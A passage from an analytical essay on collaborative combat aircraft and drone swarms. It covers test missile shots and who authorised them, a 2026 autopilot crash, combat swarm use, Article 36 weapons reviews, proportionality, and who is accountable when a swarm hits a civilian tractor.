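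Controlling a CCA from an F-22 could also reveal the jet's position, a problem that a demonstration on a friendly range can hide. F-22 crews limit radio and radar emissions because an enemy can detect them, which has made it difficult for the jet to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. A pilot who approves every missile shot has to send messages to the CCA. Near enemy sensors, the pilot may have to choose between staying hidden and keeping close control, and may prefer to give one broad order and then go silent. A realistic trial should measure how many messages the pilot sends and whether an opponent can locate the F-22 from them.

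### Missile shots and the people who authorised them

The Air Force prepared for the YFQ-44A's first missile shot in steps. Early in 2026, the jet carried inert AIM-120s (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*). Testers checked how the aircraft handled with a missile under its wing. They then tested the data link between the aircraft and the missile, using a simulated environment to check that the aircraft followed the operator's commands.

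The live shot, announced on 15 July, took place over the Mojave Desert. According to Mark Shushnar of Anduril, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the jet took off, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator then ordered the jet to engage the target, and it fired "as instructed".

When the U.S. Air Force announced this shot, it promised that a person will decide on every weapon release. In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White said the tests showed that CCA could carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

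Both statements can be true. An operator can choose the target and order the attack, and software can then steer into position, prepare the missile and choose when to launch it, as Directive 3000.09 allows. But it is then an overstatement to say that the person decides on the release, because time may pass between the order and the launch. In the intercept described in the first section, the pilot makes a separate decision once the CCA is ready to shoot. Shushnar mentions only one order. He may have simplified the events for a press statement, but it matters whether the aircraft waited for a second order.

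Suppose an operator orders an attack on an aircraft 60 km away, and the CCA needs 40 seconds to get into position. During those 40 seconds, a controller discovers that the aircraft is friendly. The operator can withhold approval if the missile needs a second one to launch, but if the first order was enough, the operator has to send a cancellation, which may arrive too late. A useful test would reclassify the target as friendly during the 40 seconds and measure how often the missile launches anyway.

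The July target was simulated, so the test could not show whether the track was correct or whether the missile would hit. This was reasonable for a first shot, because the most immediate danger was that the missile would damage the jet during launch. The test showed that a CCA could carry out an attack order with a real weapon, but not how well it would recognise an enemy.

General Atomics' aircraft fired its first AIM-120 four and a half months later. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, considers it important that the missile came from an internal bay, which helps the aircraft stay hard to detect on radar. Firing from a bay also adds steps, since the doors must open and the missile must clear them before it flies off. A successful shot is evidence that the sequence worked in those conditions, but testers would need more shots to cover other speeds and manoeuvres.

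Australia and Turkey had already hit real targets in the air. In December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 at what Breaking Defense (2026) called a "fighter-class target drone". Boeing says the crew of an F/A-18F found and tracked the target and shared the data with the other aircraft. The MQ-28 moved into position, and the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft authorised it to engage.

This is the clearest public description of who authorised a shot by a CCA-type aircraft. It also shows how control can be split between crews. The E-7A crew had a better view of the surrounding airspace than a fighter pilot would, and they didn't have to fly a fighter at the same time. But they approved an attack on a target that another crew had been tracking. If that track had been wrong, they would have needed an independent source to notice, as the Patriot operators did in 2003. They had little reason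 to doubt the track, because everyone on the range expected a target drone.

Turkey's Kızılelma launched two Gökdoğan missiles in late 2025, one of which shot down a physical target drone, according to Trevithick. Public reports focus on the aircraft and its weapons and include little about who authorised the release or which steps the software performed. The hit is good evidence that an uncrewed jet can carry out an air-to-air attack, but it doesn't show how much of the attack was autonomous, because a person at a ground station could have made every important decision.

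None of the four shots involved a target whose identity was in doubt. Testing identification would require several aircraft in the same area, some with faulty identification equipment, and a team that did not know in advance which one was hostile. Testers could simulate the launches in most of the trial, since it would test whether the software and the people pick the right aircraft. It would be cheaper than firing more missiles and more relevant to the shootdowns described in earlier sections.

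### The crash of 6 April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport owned by General Atomics in the California desert at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. It is the most serious known accident in the CCA programme, and it had nothing to do with choosing targets.

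General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company blamed "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president traced the fault to a newly designed autopilot. Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May. The YFQ-44A kept flying in the meantime.

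An autopilot needs accurate figures for its aircraft's weight and balance because both affect how the aircraft responds to the controls. If the centre of gravity is farther back than the figure the autopilot uses, for instance, the same movement of the tail surfaces pitches the nose up more sharply. There may be time to recover from the error at 5,000 metres, but an aircraft that has just taken off has very little height to lose. The public explanation doesn't cover which way the calculation was wrong.

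The flight software failed in this accident, which complicates the argument that the Air Force can change mission software freely because trusted flight software will keep the aircraft safe. A monitor that checks requests from the mission software would not have helped if the autopilot carried out a safe request badly. The argument for separating the two programs still stands, but the accident shows that the Air Force needs evidence that the flight software is reliable before depending on it, and that updates to it need much more scrutiny than a new search pattern.

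Weight and balance also change during a mission as the aircraft burns fuel and launches weapons. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kg, so the November missile shot is modest evidence that the repaired software could handle at least one such change. It doesn't show that the software can handle every fuel load or combination of weapons.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, one of the people in charge, said the crash validated the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (Defense One, 2026). His argument has some merit, because an uncrewed jet that crashes in the desert can reveal a fault at the cost of money alone, while the same fault in wartime might destroy several aircraft before anyone understood it.

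However, finding a fault by crashing doesn't show that the earlier checks were good enough. A ground simulation with the wrong weight entered might have found the same problem for almost nothing. It would help to know whether testers tried that, and whether the simulator contained the same mistake as the autopilot. Accepting test risk becomes more expensive once a fault may be in a whole production line. The company had already built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production when the type returned to flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, and the Air Force ordered more in June.

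One crash also can't give a meaningful accident rate without the number of flight hours. The YFQ-44A has no comparable crash on the public record, but that doesn't prove it is safer, because its team may have flown fewer hours, tried easier manoeuvres or been luckier.

### Swarms in combat

No uncrewed fighter of the kinds described above is publicly known to have fired at an enemy. Small drones attack people every day in Ukraine, but even a large raid may not involve a swarm. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones smuggled across the border in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot, so the raid is not evidence that the drones could coordinate among themselves.

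Many Ukrainian drones automate the last stretch of an attack, where jamming often cuts the video feed. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. The pilot can't turn the drone away at the end, but one person still chooses each target, and the drone doesn't coordinate with others.

A Wall Street Journal report of September 2025 describes the best-documented combat use of a real swarm, which ran on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used it with up to eight. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the company had tested it with 25 drones.

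In a typical attack on a trench, the officer said, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator assigns the drones an area to search for the enemy position and orders them to engage it when they find it. The scout plans a route for the other two. The drones then decide among themselves which one will drop its bomb and when, and can adjust if one runs low on battery.

This passes the rough test for a swarm, since removing one drone changes what the others do. It is less clear whether a person approves each attack. The operator could give the command to engage after seeing the trench on the scout's camera, which would keep a human in the loop, or beforehand, which would leave the drones to identify the position themselves. The officer's description fits either case. Under the American directive, the swarm could be semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the second.

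The saving in labour was also modest. A planner, a drone operator and a navigator did a job that would otherwise have taken nine people. This helps an army short of soldiers, but it still required one person for each of the three drones, and the group was far smaller than the hundred-robot swarms of the OFFSET trials.

The Journal's account is partly independent of the manufacturer because a reporter interviewed a user, but its main sources, the officer and the chief executive, both had reasons to present the software well. The number of missions alone mostly shows that the unit found the software worth using. A hundred missions would be valuable evidence if someone published how often the drones found the right trench, how many bombs missed, and what happened when the drones lost contact.

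Russia may have gone further with automated target selection. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence examined the wreckage of a Russian attack drone called the V2U and said the drone could use AI to search for and select targets. Ukrainian specialists have also reported seeing the drones fly in groups, with coloured markings that might help them recognise one another.

Investigators can learn from wreckage which computer and camera a drone carried, among other things, but they can't easily tell whether a Russian operator had approved the target before the link was lost, or whether drones that flew together were exchanging information. Ukraine's descriptions of the V2U also call for some caution, because Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons and the foreign parts inside them. It is plausible that the V2U can select targets, but the claim that groups of them act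 as a swarm in combat needs better evidence, such as recordings of their radio traffic or software recovered from several drones.

Israel probably used a swarm in combat earlier than either country. New Scientist reported that Israeli forces used a group of small drones in Gaza in May 2021 to find, identify and attack Hamas fighters. Israeli newspapers later described dozens of missions by one unit. The army has published little about how many drones were in each group or who approved attacks. "Identify" could mean that software marked a possible fighter for a soldier to check, or that it made the decision itself, and the rest of the public record doesn't show which.

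Most of the combat swarms described so far are small enough for one person to follow every drone on a screen, so they provide little experience of an operator falling behind, as could happen in the farmland mission. To begin filling that gap without extra risk in battle, an army could keep the logs from its three-drone missions, record when a person gave each command and what that person could see at the time, and replay the same attacks in a simulator with more drones and targets.

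## How is lawfulness reviewed, and who answers for a wrongful attack?

The law of war applies to an attack by a swarm as it does to an attack by a pilot. Lawyers examine a new weapon before it enters service, and commanders have to apply the law each time they use the weapon. If civilians die, investigators may have to work out who was at fault. All of this is harder when software chooses among targets, because the lawyers have to approve the selection method before anyone knows which targets it will select.

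### What the reviewers examine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains how this duty applies to military AI.

Reviewers first check whether Article 36 covers the item. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts it, as a treaty does for chemical weapons. If there is none, they apply the general rules. For example, a weapon that nobody can aim at a military target is unlawful in every use. Many weapons are lawful only in some uses, so reviewers attach conditions to them. They judge a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

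The duty to review a weapon's lawfulness begins when a state studies the weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service, though the early review can be light. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on one by the seller or another government. Germany couldn't simply adopt an American review of the Valkyrie, and its own review might have to cover legal questions about Airbus's mission system that didn't apply to the original aircraft.

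The United States hasn't joined the Protocol and reviews weapons as a matter of national policy. For an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. But Buchan notes that American reviews cover weapons and weapon systems, not methods of warfare, and he classes attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method. American lawyers could therefore approve a small armed drone without separately reviewing its use in swarm attacks.

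How much this matters depends on what counts as the weapon system. Buchan includes any sensor or software critical to an attack. He treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. By that reasoning, a review of the farmland swarm would cover its unarmed scouts and the auction that assigns targets. He also quotes a narrower 1979 US Army definition, which included only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect and would exclude the scouts.

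Buchan argues that software that helps people find targets is a means of warfare even when people make the final decision. On his reading, the software that proposes targets to a CCA's pilot needs a legal review under Article 36, although the same CCA could count as a semi-autonomous weapon and so skip the Pentagon's senior review.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 were known to review new weapons in a 2019 count cited by Buchan. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, has described the procedures of nine: the United States, Britain, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand. Other states may carry out reviews in secret, and governments usually keep their reviews confidential, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough they are. Some governments do compare procedures, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon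 Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva where officials described how their countries review autonomous weapons.

### Reviewing a weapon whose behaviour depends on its neighbours

A swarm's effects depend on the terrain, the weather, the enemy and how many of its drones are still flying. Suppose the farmland swarm passes its tests with all twenty drones in contact. If eight are lost, each of the other twelve has to search about 1.7 square kilometres instead of one. They may have less time to look at each vehicle and fewer chances to get a second view from another angle. The same software may then make more mistakes than the reviewers expected.

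Buchan adds several problems with AI. Developers can't always explain a neural network's behaviour, its training data may be incomplete, it may keep learning in service, and an enemy may tamper with it or deceive it. He warns that without a sound technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

That may be too much to expect of explanations. Reviewers need a good reason to expect similar results where the system is used next, and an explanation can help. If engineers know that the software recognises tanks by their turrets, they can predict trouble with a tank under netting. Without such knowledge, reviewers should limit approval to conditions close to those tested.

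Reviewers can attach conditions to make a system lawful to use. Buchan imagines an armed robot vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well when it drives slowly on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at speed in bad weather. The reviewers would give commanders a checklist to keep the vehicle within the speeds, terrain and weather it can handle. If conditions can't make a system lawful to use, the reviewers have to reject it.

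Writing the test results into the review would make its conditions more useful. Suppose the farmland swarm's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank in dry weather and one in 50 in rain. If it inspects 100 civilian vehicles, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in dry weather and two in rain. The reviewers could forbid use in rain and record both figures so that commanders know the reason for the rule. They could also require at least fifteen drones in contact and no more than one countdown at a time. A commander or the software can check each of these conditions, which makes them much easier to follow than "use only in a suitable environment".

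### When does an update create a new weapon?

Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but letting defensive cyber software pursue attackers into their own networks would. Others want reviews throughout a weapon's life. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest that a quicker review in the field, building on the original one, could deal with small changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an update, retraining or learning in the field should trigger the duty to review again if it changes the system's behaviour, because the system in use is no longer the one that lawyers reviewed.

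Fully reviewing every such change would be impractical for a CCA that gets new software every few weeks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the UN talks in Geneva, sets a higher threshold, saying that states should review changes that significantly alter a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets.

The part about effects is important for swarms. A new collision-avoidance rule has nothing to do with choosing targets, but it can change which drone arrives first, and so which warhead hits a tank beside a house. The engineers who write it may not realise that it has legal consequences. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) warns that American programme teams may treat material changes to an AI model as ordinary software updates. If they do, the lawyers may never hear about the changes.

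A review could list the changes that must go back to the lawyers, such as a retrained recognition model, a new type of target or a different auction rule. Testers could also rerun a fixed set of scenarios after every update and alert the lawyers if the swarm fell short of the figures in the review. The Cove proposes a trigger for new reviews even for software that only recommends targets. Hegseth set a ten-day limit for most legal reviews of counter-drone systems. That might be enough time to check a minor update, but it seems very short for the first review of a swarm.

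### Applying the law to a swarm that changes its targets

A weapon that has passed review can still be used unlawfully, so commanders must follow three rules in every attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, even when that harm wouldn't be excessive.

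Suppose software assigns a drone to a tank in an open field. Another drone hits that tank first, so the software reassigns the first drone to a second tank, beside a farmhouse where a family is sheltering. The new target is still a tank, so the attack can satisfy distinction. But the commander assessed proportionality only for the tank in the field, so nobody has considered whether the expected harm to the family would be excessive relative to the military advantage of hitting the second tank.

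When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the Protocol also requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Attackers must take civilian harm into account when choosing weapons, too. An auction that gives each task to the nearest drone does not factor in how the choice of target or weapon affects civilians.

Designers could include civilian harm in the bids. Suppose drone A is 2 km from the second tank and carries a heavy warhead, while drone B is 3 km away and carries a light one that can still destroy the tank. A wins on distance alone. If the software adds 4 km to the bid of any drone with a heavy warhead when the target is near a building, A bids 6 km, B bids 3 km and B gets the task. The 4 km figure determines how much delay is allowed to protect civilians, so the lawyers should review it along with the weapon, even if it looks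 like an engineering setting.

The rule on precautions also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching, no person can find this out in time. A commander who had a working link but chose not to use it would struggle to show that they took every feasible precaution. If jamming made supervision impossible, the legal question would be whether it was reasonable to launch a swarm that might have to attack unsupervised.

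### What counts as "the attack"?

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". That definition leaves open whether six strikes by one swarm are one attack or six, and the answer can change the result of a proportionality judgment.

Suppose six tanks are advancing on friendly troops, and destroying any four would stop the advance. The sixth is beside a farmhouse, and a strike on it would probably kill two civilians. If each strike is a separate attack and five tanks are already destroyed, the sixth strike brings little advantage and two deaths may well be excessive. If the whole mission is one attack, a commander could weigh the two deaths against the benefit of stopping the advance and conclude that they aren't excessive.

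Britain, Germany and several other states declared when they joined the Protocol that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole. This makes sense when the parts of an operation depend on one another, but the value of early strikes shouldn't excuse a later strike that isn't needed. The Protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate targets in a town or village as a single target. This rule may not apply directly to swarms, because a swarm aims at each target separately. Still, a commander who makes one proportionality judgment for targets scattered across a village comes close to what the rule forbids.

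Judging each strike alone can also be misleading. If each of six strikes has a 50% chance of killing one civilian, each might be acceptable on its own, but the commander should expect three deaths in total. It would be safer to judge the whole mission before launch and check before each strike whether the remaining military advantage still justifies the risk.

It is less clear who can make the second check. The commander knows the purpose of the mission, but that knowledge may be half an hour old. An operator who sees only one picture may not know that four tanks are already burning. Nobody makes the check in a swarm with no human supervision. The GGE on LAWS text calls for a human assessment of the legal obligations but doesn't specify whether one assessment can cover a series of strikes. The commander could release four permissions at launch and the last two only after seeing the results.

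### The swarm hits a tractor

Suppose the farmland swarm gives its operator 15 seconds to stop each attack. Twenty-seven minutes into the mission, three pictures appear at once. Two show tanks, and the third shows a tracked tractor pulling a trailer. The software has classified the tractor as a military vehicle. The operator needs ten seconds for each picture and starts with the tanks. All three countdowns end after 15 seconds, while the operator is still looking at the second picture. A drone hits the tractor and kills the driver and two passengers.

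The swarm was inside its area, within its forty-minute limit and under its cap of six attacks, and its software had classified the tractor as a permitted target. The deaths alone don't prove that anyone broke the law, because a reasonable mistake can be lawful if the attackers took all feasible precautions.

**The operator** is unlikely to have committed a war crime, which generally requires intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness. Devitt holds that people aren't morally responsible for decisions they were incapable of making. This operator couldn't have started reviewing the third picture until five seconds after the attack began. It would be different if the picture had been on the screen for a minute and the operator had seen the passengers but let the countdown run out. An operator who had walked away from the screen could face military discipline for neglecting a duty.

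The commander is responsible for the decision to launch and the precautions taken beforehand. If the weapons review allowed only one countdown at a time and the commander ignored that condition, a charge of recklessness would be much easier to support. A commander who knows that the software recently misidentified tractors as tanks also can't claim that the same error was unforeseeable.

The Cove relies on command responsibility, a separate legal basis, for strikes that AI has recommended. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, commanders must prevent and act against violations by people under their command. They can be responsible if they had information that should have warned them and failed to take feasible steps. But command responsibility for a crime requires that a subordinate committed one, and software can't commit a crime. If the operator did nothing wrong, prosecutors would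 have to focus on the commander's own decisions.

**The approving official** would probably face discipline at most, because Article 36 places the duty to review weapons on the state and doesn't make a poor review a crime. An official who hid bad test results would be in a much worse position than one who honestly misjudged them. Buchan values reviews partly because they help states and soldiers avoid liability. Conditions of use that commanders can follow do help with this, but an official could also write so many that almost any accident would breach one and look like the commander's fault.

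**The maker** might have to fix the software under its contract, and in some countries the victims' families might sue over a defective product. American law makes that difficult. In 1992, a US appeals court dismissed a suit over the Iranian airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes, including claims against companies that helped build the ship's combat system. Criminal charges against the maker's staff would probably require more than a faulty product, such as knowingly helping a customer attack civilians.

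**The state** is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts any individual. If the attack broke the law, for instance because its forces failed to take feasible precautions, the state may owe compensation. But the tractor driver's family may have no court in which to claim it, because states are often immune from suits in foreign courts and only states can bring cases at the International Court of Justice. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner, and the two countries settled in 1996, eight years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

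### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that nobody can fairly answer for a learning machine whose behaviour its makers and users can neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, programmers can't be held responsible if they warned users that the machine might choose badly, commanders can't be held responsible if they couldn't control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

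The usual reply is that the law already assigns responsibility to people and states. Somebody chose to launch the swarm, and the state is responsible for what its forces do, however the software works. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon among civilians can be at fault for that decision even without knowing which civilians it will kill. The GGE on LAWS text likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

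This reply covers many cases, including the one in which the commander ignored the review, but not an accident in which everyone acted reasonably and the drones' interactions produced a result nobody could have foreseen. Ordinary weapons cause such accidents too, as when a hidden defect makes a shell fall short. With swarms, however, an organisation may also fail to foresee a danger because it didn't test enough. If ignorance were a complete defence, careful testing could increase the organisation's legal risk, so legal responsibility should also depend on what it ought to have found out. A state could promise compensation without proof of fault, which would help the families even when nobody deserves punishment.

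Another danger, described by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, is that the nearest human operator takes the blame for something they had little control over. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

This could easily happen in the tractor case, where an army could truthfully announce that a trained operator had the power to stop the attack and didn't. It is more useful to ask who decided that three countdowns could run at once. Longo expects blame to fall on the nearest operator unless organisations state explicitly what each role is accountable for. He also warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical ability to interrupt or disagree.

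So the responsibility gap and the crumple zone can occur in the same accident, if the operator is blamed even though nobody had enough control to deserve it.

### Which records would an investigator need?

The GGE on LAWS text says states must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. For the tractor, the investigators would need more than a log entry showing that the countdown had ended:

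| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The commander's order, with the maps and pictures used | Whether the limits were reasonable at launch |
| The weapons review, its test results and its conditions | Whether the commander used the swarm as approved |
| The software version on each drone and its update history | Whether an unreviewed change caused the mistake |
| The drone's images and its confidence in the classification | Whether the tractor was recognisable |
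| The auction bids and messages between drones | Why this drone went to this target |
| A replay of the operator's screen, with times | What the operator could see, and for how long |
| Earlier errors and near misses | Whether the commander or the maker had been warned |

The Cove proposes a similar record after each AI-recommended strike, listing the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to check the target, and any doubts about the training data. Units would pass these records up so that commanders could spot repeated faults. Successful strikes would be worth recording too, because a log of accidents alone can't show how often operators had too little time.

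Swarms make some of these records hard to keep. An attack drone may destroy its own memory when it explodes, so it needs to send its last images to another drone or to the operator first. If jamming prevents that, investigators may have to rely on what nearby drones recorded. The clocks on the drone and the operator's screen also have to agree, because with a 15-second countdown, a two-second difference could make a timely order to stop look late.

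Investigators also need legal access to the evidence. The maker may treat its model as a trade secret, and an ally may own the software that proposed the target. The Cove describes a commander with ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation from a partner's system that the commander "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". An army can require access in its contracts and agreements before it uses such a system, while the supplier still has a reason to agree.
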